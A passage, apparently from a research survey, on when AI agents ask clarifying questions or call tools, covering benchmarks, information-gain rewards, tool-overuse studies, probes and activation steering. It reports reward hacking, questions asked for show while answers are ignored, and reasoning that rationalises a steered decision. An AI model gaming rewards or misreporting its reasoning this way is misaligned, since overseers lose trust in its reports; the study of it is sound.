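| GPT-4o | 0.296 | 14.6% | 0.450 |
| GPT-4o, best of several | 0.476 | 1.2% | 0.471 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.242 | 18.5% | 0.367 |
| Llama-4-Scout, best of several | 0.469 | 0.2% | 0.393 |

One of Llama-4-Scout's zero-gain questions was "Is there a ship in row A?" That is a sensible question on an empty board, but by that point in the game the answer was the same for every arrangement in the sample. The weaker models could write better questions, since a simple filter found some among their own drafts.

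Better questions alone barely improved the two weak models' play. A program that asked no questions and always shot at the square most likely to hold a ship scored 0.614, about the same as the humans and far better than either weak model, even though those models asked 14 or 15 questions per game. When a program chose Llama-4-Scout's shots using the answers to the model's own questions, the score rose from 0.367 to 0.685. The answers therefore held useful information that the model had failed to turn into good shots. The model probably couldn't work out what the answers implied, although to an observer it might seem to be ignoring them.

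When programs chose the questions, the shots and when to ask, Llama-4-Scout scored 0.764 and GPT-4o 0.782, both better than GPT-5. The rule was to ask only if the expected chance of a hit after the answer, discounted by 5% for waiting, exceeded the chance of a hit now. This rule also stopped the weak models from using up most of their questions at the start.

The same researchers also tried Guess Who?, in which a player has eight questions and one guess to identify one of 100 characters. Wasted questions were already rare in this game. GPT-4o asked none, and only 0.6% of Llama-4-Scout's questions had zero gain. Better questions also helped more, raising GPT-4o's success rate from 62% to 73% and Llama-4-Scout's from 30% to 45%. It may be easier to see what follows from "the character wears a hat" than from "part of a ship lies in row F". If so, the rate of wasted questions depends heavily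 on how hard it is to keep track of what one knows, and the Battleship figures aren't a general rate for these models.

### Results on newer models

Models have quickly become better at asking informative questions. *Loose LIPS Sink Ships* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2024) used an earlier, single-question version of Battleship and found that 97% of people's questions carried some information, compared with 59% of GPT-4's, even when GPT-4 had examples to imitate. Some of GPT-4's failures were questions that the researchers' software couldn't interpret, so the two studies aren't strictly comparable. Still, by 2025 GPT-5 was wasting fewer questions than people did.

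*Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (Potash, 2026) tested six more recent models on a harder game. The questioner sees between 4 and 1,024 paragraphs from Wikipedia and must find the one Potash secretly chose. A second copy of the model sees only that paragraph and answers "yes" or "no". The questioner gets just enough questions to succeed if each one halves the possibilities, which means ten for 1,024 paragraphs. If it uses even one to ask something it could have deduced, its chance of winning is at most half.

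Kimi K3 won all 36 of its games that had 64 paragraphs or fewer, so it could have wasted very few questions in them. Across all sizes, it won 82% of its games, the highest rate of the six models. Claude Opus 5 had the lowest, 41%.

Potash estimates the information in each model's opening questions from how often the answer was "yes". The answer was "yes" 49% of the time for Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which gives 1.000 bits, and 22% of the time for Claude Opus 5, which gives 0.760 bits. Across the six models, this estimate correlates strongly with the win rate (*r* = 0.88), but wrong answers distort it. Of 34 answers by Claude Opus 5 that three judges all considered mistaken, 32 were a false "no". Pooling the answers can also hide wasted questions. A model that asked only questions whose answers it knew, half of them "yes" and half "no", would score a full bit while learning nothing. The win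 rates are better evidence that these models rarely waste questions, at least when the prompt lists every possibility.

Some of the models found questions that split the possibilities evenly. In one game with 1,024 paragraphs, GPT-5.6 Sol first asked whether the subject's name began with a numeral or a letter from A to G. Claude Opus 5 asked whether the subject was an individual human, as it had with 16 paragraphs. The likely answer was "no", because people make up much less than half of the set.

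On ambiguous requests, newer models may instead ask too few questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini as an ordinary reasoning agent and found that it asked very few questions once its reasoning effort was set above "low". Its responses were less accurate than REVOIR's. The model seems to have used the extra reasoning mostly to compose a response, and little of it to consider whether it had understood the request.

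### Where the numbers come from

The formulas need a complete set of possibilities, their probabilities and a score. Games supply all three, but a request to tidy up some configuration files supplies none. REVOIR has a language model invent the possibilities, typically five, and rate each from 0 to 10, because trustworthy probabilities may not exist. If none of the five includes a backup script on another machine, a question about other machines will look worthless.

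An agent that estimates its own probabilities can also skip a useful question because it is overconfident. Suppose it believes there is a 0.99 chance that the user wants the files deleted, when 0.95 would be justified. If deleting them wrongly means a loss of 100, the agent values the question at 1, which is no more than the penalty for asking. The question is actually worth 5. Dong and colleagues found that models' stated probabilities were reasonably accurate for guessing animals but less so for diagnosing diseases. Their agent still matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. In one of the two exceptions, the agent lost 0.20 points for each question and finished with −0.96 points, while an agent that asked nothing finished with 0.

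The penalty for asking a question is also largely a guess. Dong and colleagues apply a fixed penalty per question, while REVOIR penalizes messages that exceed a word limit. Neither penalty was set by measuring how much real users mind.

The final difficulty is that nearly all these methods look only one step ahead. Suppose an agent has to move data between two servers, each equally likely to run the old or the new version of some software. A direct copy works only if the versions match, and a conversion works only if they differ. The right method is worth 10 and the wrong one 0, so guessing is worth 5 on average. Learning the version on one server doesn't help, because the other is still equally likely to match or differ. A one-step calculation therefore values each question at zero, and the agent guesses. Asking about both servers would have raised the expected payoff from 5 to 10, minus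 2 for the two questions.

An agent that pursued information gain about the two versions would have asked both questions, since each answer provides a full bit. Planning several questions ahead would also solve the problem, but Grand and colleagues note that this is PSPACE-hard in general, so computer scientists know of no efficient method and doubt that one exists. Anyone who wants to show that an agent's question was pointless therefore has to consider the questions that followed it, because its answer may have mattered only in combination with theirs.

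## Clarifying questions that the task already answers

It is hard to prove that a question about a real request was unnecessary, because real requests seldom come with a list of what is missing. Researchers therefore take a complete task and delete a detail from it, so that they know exactly what the agent lacks. They can then distinguish questions about the deleted detail, which show that the agent has found the gap, from known-answer questions, which ask about something still in the task description.

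### Deleting a detail on purpose

*LHAW*, from the company Scale AI, applies this method to long office, coding and tool-use tasks. In one task, the agent must calculate each employee's total earnings from an attendance file and a list of salary rates, then save them in a spreadsheet with the columns "Name" and "Total Earnings". The altered version leaves out only the instruction to calculate earnings.

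The method has four steps:

1. A language model lists the details in a task. It scores each one 0, 0.5 or 1 for criticality (how badly a wrong value would damage the result) and for guessability (whether the agent could recover the detail without being told).
2. Each detail gets a priority of criticality × (1 − guessability). The name of a required output file scores 1 × (1 − 0) = 1, because nobody could guess it. The name of an input file scores 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5, because the agent might find it by listing the folder.
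3. The language model rewrites the task without one or two of the details.
4. Agents attempt the altered task several times. If they always fail, the missing detail is critical. If they always succeed, they can evidently infer it. Mixed results form a third group.

The fourth step catches mistakes in the first. If a task asks for all users aged 18 to 34, deleting the ages leaves a different but complete task, so the agent has nothing to ask about. The researchers discarded such cases and kept 285 altered tasks.

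When an agent asks a question, another language model replies as a simulated user. This model can see the original task. If the agent asks for a detail that was deleted from the task, the model supplies it. Otherwise, it tells the agent to use its judgement.

The method is not perfect. In the payroll example, the researchers expect the agent to ask what calculation to perform, but the agent could almost work that out from the column heading "Total Earnings".

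Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, use the same idea in AskBench, a benchmark built from exam-style questions. A question about a 65-year-old man with diabetes, hypertension and acute chest pain becomes one about "a patient" with chest pain, and a checklist records the missing details. They count a question as redundant only if the model asks it after settling every item on the checklist, so they miss a pointless question asked before an important one.

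### Which models ask too much

In *LHAW*, a language model judges each run in which the agent asked a question. It can flag over-clarification for three reasons: the agent repeated itself or asked about something the user had already said, it asked about information in the task prompt, or it asked at least three questions for little improvement. The judge has a separate flag for questions about details the agent could have found by exploring, such as a file name in an open folder. *LHAW* counts these as badly targeted questions, so its over-clarification figures may miss some of them.

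| Model | Runs with questions | Over-clarified | Under-clarified | Used a correct answer badly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 280 | 38% | 21% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 167 | 22% | 25% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 188 | 15% | 25% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153 | 12% | 27% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 132 | 8% | 31% | 12% |

GPT-5.2 over-clarified much more than the other models, and the two Gemini models under-clarified slightly more. The Gemini difference is probably larger than the table shows, because the table leaves out runs in which the agent asked nothing. On the coding tasks, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 81% of runs and Gemini 3 Flash in none.

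The researchers measure efficiency by dividing the improvement in an agent's success rate by the total number of questions it asked. An agent succeeds on a task if at least one of its three attempts succeeds. On the tool-use tasks, being able to ask questions raised the success rates of both GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 32 percentage points. Sonnet gained 0.17 points per question and GPT-5.2 gained 0.07, so GPT-5.2 asked more than twice as many questions. On the 20 tool-use tasks where agents could infer the missing detail, GPT-5.2's success rate fell from 95% to 85% when it could ask, though the difference is only two tasks.

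Asking often helped GPT-5.2 on the coding tasks, raising its success rate from 69% to 91%. Sonnet asked in only 11% of runs, and its success rate did not improve.

The benefit per question also shrinks quickly as the number of questions grows, which an average doesn't show. The researchers varied what they told Sonnet about how busy the user was and measured its improvement on a score that gives partial credit. When told the user was very busy, Sonnet asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 points. With the original instructions, it asked 186 and gained 23.3. When told the user was waiting to help, it asked 266 and gained 25.6. The first 62 extra questions thus added about 0.11 points each, and the next 80 about 0.03 each. Most of those 80 were presumably about things Sonnet already had or didn't need.

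These rates may overstate how much the models ask in ordinary use, because the prompt told agents that the task might be missing critical information and that an automatic grader would look for exact answers. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, ran three of the same models on some of the office tasks, again with a tool for asking the user. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, compared with 87% in *LHAW*. Sonnet asked in 23%, compared with 79%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none, compared with 32%. How often a model asks seems to depend on the set-up about as much as on the model.

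### Whether the real problem is asking too little

In ordinary question answering, models have tended to ask far too little. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 factual questions, 575 of which were ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, has a different answer for each film version. The models answered the questions and, separately, judged whether each one was ambiguous. Most models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions when judging them, but even the model that asked most often requested clarification in only about 5% of its answers to such questions. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages made the models ask even less.

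Su and Cardie suggest that training rewards direct answers because human raters find them helpful, but they didn't test this in their experiment. The models they used, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old.

Most of these models were noticeably worse at recognising clear questions than ambiguous ones, because they classified clear questions as ambiguous. If they had asked for clarification every time they detected an ambiguity, they would have asked many needless questions.

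*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on six behaviours that help people stay in control of their decisions, including asking clarifying questions. Every test of clarifying questions leaves out crucial information, and a model loses 4 of 10 points if its questions miss the most important gap. These tests can detect a model that asks nothing or asks about the wrong thing, but not one that asks when nothing is missing. A model that opened every conversation with a clarifying question could do well on them and still be tiresome to use. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that experienced users may prefer a best guess to a question.

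The same model can ask too much and too little, because noticing that something is missing is a different skill from working out what it is. Suppose the payroll task doesn't give the overtime rate. An agent might ask whether the output should be a spreadsheet, which the file name already settles, and then guess the rate. In *LHAW*, the judge found over-clarification in 38% of the runs where GPT-5.2 asked questions, under-clarification in 21% and badly targeted questions in 47%. All three rates were higher in the runs that failed. Telling GPT-5.2 to ask less would probably reduce over-clarification but worsen under-clarification.

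A model can also have a low rate of needless questions because it hardly asks anything. In AskBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 never asked a redundant question about the exam questions with missing details, but they had settled every item on the checklist before answering only about 12% of the time.

A fairer test includes both tasks where the agent should ask and tasks where it shouldn't. *AgentAbstain* has 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks. The agent should act in one version, but a single change in the other means it should refuse or ask for clarification. An agent that always acts or always asks gets no pair fully right. On average, the 17 models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, correctly handled 81% of the tasks where they should act and 59% of the tasks where they should refuse or ask. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both versions right in 59.5% of all pairs and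 in 69% of the pairs where the change was a missing detail.

Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better when it should hold back (79%) than when it should act (76.5%). The test counts refusals and questions together, and an agent can also fail a task by making a mistake, so these figures don't measure how often Opus asked a needless question. HiL-Bench, another 2026 benchmark, also penalises both asking too much and failing to ask for help, according to Gulati and colleagues.

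### When in the task the agent asks

Whether a question is needless can depend on when the agent asks it. To measure how much timing matters, Gulati and colleagues supplied the missing information in 84 of the *LHAW* tasks at a fixed point, between 10% and 90% of the way through, instead of waiting for agents to ask. They calculated these percentages from the number of actions the same agent takes when nothing is missing.

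Agents benefited from learning a task's goal early. On tool-use tasks with an unclear goal, they succeeded 78% of the time if they got the information 10% of the way through, 50% at the 30% point and 39% at the 70% point. Without it, they succeeded 40% of the time. Missing inputs, such as which data source to use, were less urgent. Agents that got this information at the 10% point succeeded 46% of the time, compared with 36% for those that got it halfway through and 33% for those that never got it.

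These results come from only 18 and 28 combinations of task and model. On the office tasks, agents failed so often even with full information that the timing made little difference.

An agent that asks early may ask about something it would soon have found for itself. Gulati and colleagues mention this risk but didn't measure it, because their agents received the information without asking. Their results on missing inputs are consistent with it, though, since agents partly made up for those gaps by exploring. An agent doesn't need to ask which attendance file to use if the folder contains only one, but it can't know that until it opens the folder. It therefore seems best to ask about an unclear goal immediately, but to explore before asking about inputs.

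When the agents could choose for themselves, they asked late. GPT-5.2's first question came 43% of the way through a session on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's came halfway through. Gulati and colleagues call GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier" because it asked in 52% of sessions. The rate alone doesn't justify that label, because every task was missing information.

### Rewarding a question for what its answer adds

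Developers can train a model to ask better questions through reinforcement learning, which uses numerical rewards to make the model more likely to repeat behaviour that scored well. The difficulty is deciding how much reward a question deserves. Two recent methods base the reward on how much the answer helps.

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, present a method called CIGAsk. In their main example, a user asks for a company's "operating loss carryforward amount", but the table gives figures for both 2018 and 2019. The method scores a clarifying question as follows:

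1. The model asks which period the user means. A simulated user, who knows the intended year, replies that it is 2019.
2. A frozen copy of the model, which training does not change, reads the conversation and estimates the probability of the correct final answer.
3. The frozen copy makes the estimate again with the user's reply removed but the question left in.
4. The method compares the two estimates.

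If *y* is the correct answer, the counterfactual information gain is

CIG = log *P*(*y* | conversation with the reply) − log *P*(*y* | conversation without the reply)

Suppose the frozen copy gives the correct amount a probability of 0.5 without the reply and 0.95 with it. The gain is ln(0.95/0.5), or about 0.64. If the user had specified 2019 from the start, both probabilities would be about 0.95 and the gain would be close to zero. The gain from asking "Could you provide more context?" would also be close to zero if the user only repeated the request in reply, as happened in one of the published examples.

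Unlike expected information gain, CIG scores only the answer the agent received, and it requires the correct final result. Developers can therefore use it in training, but a deployed agent can't use it to decide whether to ask.

CIG gives no signal when the model asks nothing, so it does little to teach a model that rarely asks questions to ask them. CIGAsk therefore adds a second reward, based on labels that mark which requests are ambiguous. The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request and loses 0.3 for not asking. It also loses 0.3 for asking about a clear request and gets nothing for answering one directly.

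*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* describes the second method, which treats a question as an attempt to update the model's beliefs about what the user wants. Let *x* be the conversation so far, *Q* the question, *A* the answer, *G* a written statement of the user's true goal and *L* the length of that statement in tokens (words or pieces of words). The reward is

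*R* = (1/*L*) × [log *P*(*G* | *x*, *Q*, *A*) − log *P*(*G* | *x*)]

The reward is positive if the exchange makes the true goal seem more likely, zero if the model asks nothing, and negative if the exchange distracts from the goal. Asking nothing is therefore better than asking a question that only adds clutter.

The researchers used this reward to train a small model that asks questions on behalf of a customer-service agent. Training reduced the model's interventions from 4.2 per task to 1.3. With the trained model, the agent completed 17.8% of tasks on average across retail and airline work, compared with 14.9% with the untrained model and 15.4% with no questions. The differences are small, and there were only 50 airline tasks.

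The researchers used a simulated user that gives details only in reply to specific, relevant questions. If it revealed the goal in reply to any question, a generic question would get as much reward as a precise one, and the model would learn to "hack the reward" without learning what to ask.

The two formulas also treat leading questions differently. Suppose the model asks, "You mean 2019, don't you?" and the user says yes. CIG includes the question in the context for both estimates, so the frozen copy already has "2019" in its context before the reply arrives, and the reply adds little. The belief-update reward credits the question and answer together, so a model could earn some of it just by stating its own correct guess. Finding out whether models learn to exploit this would take an experiment.

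The belief-update method also differs from CIGAsk by scoring with the model being trained instead of a frozen copy. When Li and colleagues tried this in CIGAsk, the accuracy score fell from 0.795 to 0.607, possibly because the reward kept shifting as the model changed. The belief-update method still improved results, so a frozen copy may not always be necessary.

### Whether rewards teach models to ask for show

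If training rewards asking questions, a model might learn to ask them whether or not it needs the answers. There is fairly good evidence that some rewards increase needless questions, but very little evidence about questions asked purely for show.

AskBench's training method illustrates the first problem. On a turn meant for gathering information, the model loses 2 points for giving a final answer and 0.8 for asking a question that matches nothing on the checklist. It gains 0.8 for a question that covers part of the checklist and 1 for one that covers all of it. A model that can't tell what is missing therefore scores higher by asking an irrelevant question than by answering. Every training task also had something missing or false in it, so the model got no practice at recognising a complete request.

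Zhao and colleagues then tested their models on a separate set of tasks, some vague and some clear. Before training, the model asked questions on 65% of the vague tasks and none of the clear ones. After training, one version asked questions on 94% of the vague tasks and 38% of the clear ones, and another did so on all of the vague tasks and half of the clear ones. Every rate reported for the clear tasks is a multiple of one eighth, so there may have been only eight clear tasks.

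A larger test gave a similar result. It used 400 questions containing false claims that the model had to correct. After training on such questions, the model asked something redundant in 46% of them, up from 1% before. Zhao and colleagues regard needless questions as a secondary matter of efficiency, and their training did make answers more accurate overall.

CIGAsk gives a clearer comparison because Li and colleagues trained versions with and without each reward. All four versions in the table also received a reward for correct answers. The accuracy score runs from 0 to 1.

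| Rewards for asking | Asked about ambiguous requests | Asked about clear requests | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.683 |
| Information gain only | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.736 |
| Bonus based on labels only | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.744 |
| Both | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |

The information-gain reward on its own nearly doubled the number of useful questions and hardly changed the number of needless ones. The bonus increased both, even though it penalised asking about a clear request as heavily as it rewarded asking about an ambiguous one. Adding information gain to the bonus raised the rate of needless questions further, which is harder to explain. Each version comes from a single training run, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

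About 16% of the requests in this dataset are ambiguous, so in every 1,000 requests, the model trained with both rewards would ask clarifying questions on roughly 140 ambiguous ones and 218 clear ones. Most of its questions would be unnecessary, although it gave the most accurate answers of the four models.

Needless questions can be honest mistakes, however. The nearest thing to a sham consultation in these experiments is a failure that Li and colleagues call self-completion, in which the model wrote a clarifying question and then a plausible answer to it, without waiting for the user. The model may simply have failed to stop writing at the right point, which wouldn't involve any pretence. Self-completion was one of the two main ways in which questions failed. Removing the bonus for asking roughly doubled the overall failure rate, so the bonus seems to have made self-completion less common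 in this experiment.

Rewarding questions for how good they sound may be riskier. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* replaced the belief-update reward with a language model's scores for the quality of each question. On retail tasks, the agent did equally well with either reward. On airline tasks, which neither version had trained on, it succeeded 17.3% of the time with the belief-update reward, 14.3% with no questions, and 8.0% with the quality scores. The model trained on these scores had apparently learned to write questions that sounded good but made the agent worse at unfamiliar tasks.

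None of these rewards for asking depends on whether the agent uses the answer. In CIGAsk, the frozen copy scores how much a reply helps, so a model can earn the full reward for a question and then ignore the reply. Accuracy is rewarded separately, so a model that had already settled on the right answer could ask, ignore the reply and earn both rewards.

The last column of the *LHAW* table gives some evidence of how agents use the answers they get. In 7% to 15% of runs where the agent asked questions, it received correct information but failed to use it properly. This category includes agents that ignored the answer, misapplied it or used only part of it, so it doesn't show how many had decided what to do before they asked.

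## Tool calls for known facts, and choices made before the call

An agent can also call a tool to answer a question whose answer it already knows, such as using a calculator to add 21 and 59. The call wastes only a little money and time, but in the log it looks like a check. Tools also make needless questions easier to study, because researchers can remove the tool and see whether the same model can answer the same question without it.

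### What counts as a needless call

One model may need a calculator for 867 × 671 and another may not. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, therefore define need separately for each model. They ran each model ten times on each question without tools and counted a tool as unnecessary only if all ten answers were correct. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025) introduced the term "tool overuse" for such calls in *SMART*. They measured it as the share of all questions on which a model uses a tool but could have answered without one.

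Cheng and colleagues then gave four small open models a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems and a search tool for 817 factual questions, and let the models decide when to use each tool. The rates below are calculated from their counts.

| Model | Used calculator when unnecessary | Used calculator when necessary | Searched when unnecessary | Searched when necessary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 45% | 76% | 18% | 32% |
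| Qwen3-4B | 15% | 30% | 34% | 40% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14% | 26% | 21% | 43% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31% | 25% | 17% | 26% |

A model that called tools exactly when it needed them would call them on 0% of the problems it could solve alone and 100% of the problems it couldn't. None of the models comes close, and Llama-3.2-3B used the calculator more often on problems it could solve than on problems it couldn't.

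Some of these "needless" calls were reasonable double-checks. A model that gets a problem right 90% of the time still has a 35% chance of getting it right in all ten runs, and a calculator doesn't make the slips a language model does. But double-checking can't explain much of the overuse. When Cheng and colleagues required fifteen correct answers instead of ten, the share of arithmetic problems on which Qwen3-8B needed the calculator rose by only 2 percentage points. The model made needless calls on 38% of all the problems.

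### Recognising the need and acting on it

To find out where the decision to call a tool goes wrong, Cheng and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that predict something about a model from its internal activations. One probe predicted whether the model needed the tool, and another predicted whether it would call it. Both worked fairly well on arithmetic, but on factual questions the need for the tool was much harder to predict.

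If a model called tools because it recognised a need for them, the two probes should rely on similar patterns in the activations. But at the last point before the model starts to write, those patterns are almost unrelated. In the larger Llama-3.1-70B, their similarity was −0.018 on arithmetic and 0.026 on factual questions, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. For two of the smaller models, Cheng and colleagues also compared whether each question actually needed a tool, what the first probe predicted, and what the model did. In most of the errors, the probe correctly predicted the need but the model did the opposite, often when the probe was very confident. They call this the knowing-doing gap.

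The information can improve the models' decisions. When the researchers used the first probe to force or block calls on new questions, Qwen3-8B's wrong decisions on arithmetic fell from 42% to 9%, and Llama-3.1-8B's wrong decisions on factual questions fell from 29% to 16%.

Even if a probe can predict when a model needs a tool for arithmetic, the model may not know that it needs one. Harder sums tend to be longer, so the probe could be picking up only the length of the expression, and a model can represent that a sum is long without representing that it is likely to get it wrong. Cheng and colleagues suggest this kind of surface cue as the reason need is easier to predict on arithmetic.

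Asking the model directly whether it needs a tool works worse. When Cheng and colleagues had models first say whether a tool was necessary, Llama-3.1-8B answered "no" for every factual question. The extra step also reversed Qwen3-8B's decision about calling a tool on 49% of the arithmetic problems. Larger models can have this problem too. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) found that GPT-5.5 sometimes calls a tool despite reporting that it doesn't need one.

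### Why telling a model to hold back doesn't work

In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested six open models in 18 simulated environments with tasks of graded difficulty. The easy tasks include naming the capital of France. The hard ones include arithmetic with numbers in the trillions and questions about invented people and events, which a model can't have learned about in training. With no instructions on when to use tools, the models averaged about one to two calls per task. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks.

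Telling the models to use tools "only if necessary" changed almost nothing. Telling them that tools were expensive and to use them sparingly did reduce calls, but some of those calls were needed. Averaged over the six models, this instruction cut 0.55 calls per easy task and lowered accuracy by 6.3 percentage points. On hard tasks it cut only 0.35 calls per task and lowered accuracy by 11.1 points, so accuracy fell almost three times as much for each call cut. This makes sense because the instruction makes a model less likely to call tools in general, without specifying which tasks need them.

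Having the models first reason about whether they needed a tool removed more of the calls on easy tasks, but performance on hard tasks still fell. Both Llama models largely stopped using tools. They wrote that they were going to call one but never produced a valid call, and Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell from 83% to 48%.

A probe did much better than the models' written reasoning. Sun and colleagues trained it on the activations just before a model writes its first word, and it separated tasks that needed a tool from those that didn't with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96. AUROC is the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen task that needs a tool than to one that doesn't, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probe also worked within each difficulty level (0.83 to 0.96), which suggests it hadn't merely learned to tell easy tasks from hard ones. However, Sun and colleagues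 counted a tool as unnecessary if the model succeeded once without it, a much looser standard than requiring ten successes out of ten.

The researchers then used the probe to choose the opening sentence of each response, which announced either a direct answer or a tool call. The model wrote the rest of the response from there. This removed 38% of the calls and lowered accuracy by 1.7 points.

The two studies disagree about how models behave by default. Sun and colleagues consistently found too many calls, while on arithmetic, three of the four models in the other study skipped necessary calls more often than they made needless ones. Both studies tested Llama-3.1-8B. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) offers a plausible explanation. In its account, the scaffold (the instructions and tool descriptions around the request) creates a general tendency to call, which the content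 of the request then suppresses. If this is right, the rate of needless calls depends heavily on the set-up, as the rate of needless clarifying questions does.

### Two proposed causes of overuse

In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) also tested larger commercial models on school-level maths problems with a Python interpreter available. On problems that a model could solve without the interpreter at least half the time, GPT-5.2 averaged 0.10 calls per problem, Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.44 and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 0.86.

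Zeng and colleagues first propose that models underestimate what they know. They had Qwen3-8B attempt each problem 1,024 times without tools. When tools were available, it averaged 2.2 calls on problems it had solved more than 90% of the time without them, and often made none on problems it had almost never solved. The experiment measured only what the model did, so this pattern could equally reflect misjudgement or the knowing-doing gap, though the probe results favour the gap.

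The other proposed cause is training that rewards only a correct final answer. Let *P*₁ be the chance of a correct answer with the tool and *P*₀ the chance without it. Let *R* be the reward for being correct, Δ*C* the extra cost of using the tool and *λ* the weight that training gives to cost. The best policy is to call the tool if

*P*₁ − *P*₀ > (*λ*/*R*) × Δ*C*

With *λ* = 0, any improvement justifies a call, even one from 99.00% to 99.01%. When Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with such a reward, its calls per competition maths problem rose from 2.2 to 6.8.

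They then added a penalty of 0.05 per call to correct answers, with rewards running from −1 to +1. A call now has to raise the chance of a correct answer by about 2.5 percentage points to be worth making. Compared with the original reward, the 7B model's calls fell from 5.1 to 1.7 per problem and its accuracy fell by 1.1 points. A 32B model's calls fell from 2.8 to 1.1, and it became slightly more accurate. The study has stronger evidence that the reward causes extra calls than that misjudgement does, because the researchers changed the reward directly and the calls fell.

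Zeng and colleagues also argue that needless calls make answers worse. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on the easy problems fell from 98% to 86% when it had the tool. Some of that drop comes from how they chose the problems. They counted a problem as easy if the model had done well on it without tools, and part of that success was luck, so a second round of attempts would probably have gone slightly worse even without the tool.

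A tool can also lower a model's accuracy without being called. Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Get in the Way*, asked six models 500 simple questions with and without a related but useless tool, such as a weather lookup for a question about weather instruments. Correct answers fell from 98.2% without the tool to 63.5% with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it used the tool in only 7.8% of cases. When given the weather tool, it replied that it could only provide weather information instead of naming the anemometer, which it could do without the tool. Grok 4.1 Fast answered every question correctly, so the effect is not universal. When a model does worse with tools, needless calls aren't necessarily the cause.

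### Training on the difference a tool makes

A reward for correct answers is the same whether a tool call produced the answer or merely preceded it. *TACO* (2026) addresses this by having the model answer just before a call and again afterwards. The call earns credit if a wrong answer becomes right, loses credit if a right answer becomes wrong, and earns nothing if the outcome stays the same. Looking up something the model already knows is therefore neither rewarded nor penalized.

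Zou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CoBRA*, compare whole attempts instead. Their method works as follows:

1. Train two versions of the same model, one that never searches and one that always does.
2. Have both answer each question. Score each attempt for correctness, minus a penalty for searches, and subtract the first version's score from the second's.
3. Train a new copy to imitate whichever version clearly won on each question, leaving out the close cases.
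4. Continue with reinforcement learning on the close cases. For each question, force some attempts to search and others not to, and reward whichever choice scores better on average.

The difference in step 2 is roughly the value of information described in the earlier section, estimated from the model's results with and without search.

The trained model, CoBRA, searched on 16.4% of the questions where answering from memory had done better, and failed to search on only 1.2% of those where searching had done better. For Search-R1-3B, which was trained on final answers, these rates were 99.9% and 0.1%, so it searched almost regardless of the question. Across five sets of questions, CoBRA answered 57% correctly with 1.24 searches per question, while Search-R1-3B answered 53% correctly with 1.56.

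On the questions that favoured memory, CoBRA got 58% right, compared with 76% for the version that never searched, a gap that these averages don't show. Needless searches could account for at most 16 of those 18 points, even if every one had ruined a correct answer, so the training seems to have made the model's unaided answers somewhat worse.

Zou and colleagues' results also complicate the explanation based on rewards. One of their comparison models, trained by standard reinforcement learning without the comparison between branches, stopped searching entirely. Such training can evidently push a model to either extreme, perhaps depending on which habit is rewarded first.

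### Choices made before any reasoning

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) tested whether the reasoning that many models now write before they act produces their decisions. They used two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, and two sets of tasks where the model had to decide whether to call a tool. They trained probes to predict the decision from the activations just before the first word of reasoning. AUROC was above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and task set, and above 0.95 in three.

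The prediction's accuracy dropped about 5% of the way into the reasoning, then recovered to nearly 100% by the end. The early and late predictions agreed more than 80% of the time. In the remaining cases the prediction changed, so the reasoning may have mattered.

A successful prediction doesn't prove that the model has already chosen. If a user asks for the weather in Paris and a weather tool is available, anyone can predict the call from the request alone. Esakkiraja and colleagues therefore tried to change the decision by steering, which means adding a pattern to a model's activations while it runs. Their pattern was the average activation before tool calls minus the average before decisions not to call. Adding it should push the model towards a call, and subtracting it should push the model away. They tried adding it on 100 examples where the model had originally not called a tool, and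 subtracting it on 100 where it had.

| Model and task set | Calls suppressed | Calls induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

These are the rates at the strongest setting. As a control, the researchers steered with a pattern of similar strength taken from an unrelated true-or-false task. It changed none of the decisions, so the effect didn't come just from disturbing the model. But they kept applying the tool-call pattern while the model was reasoning, so the experiment shows that the pattern influences the decision but doesn't show that the decision was final before the reasoning began.

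The models' written reasoning is more troubling in the cases where steering changed their decisions. In one example, the user says "play baby Shark" and the only tool available sets the volume. Qwen3-4B normally explains that it can't play songs. Under steering, it noted the same problem but concluded that "the correct action is to set the volume to 100" and made the call.

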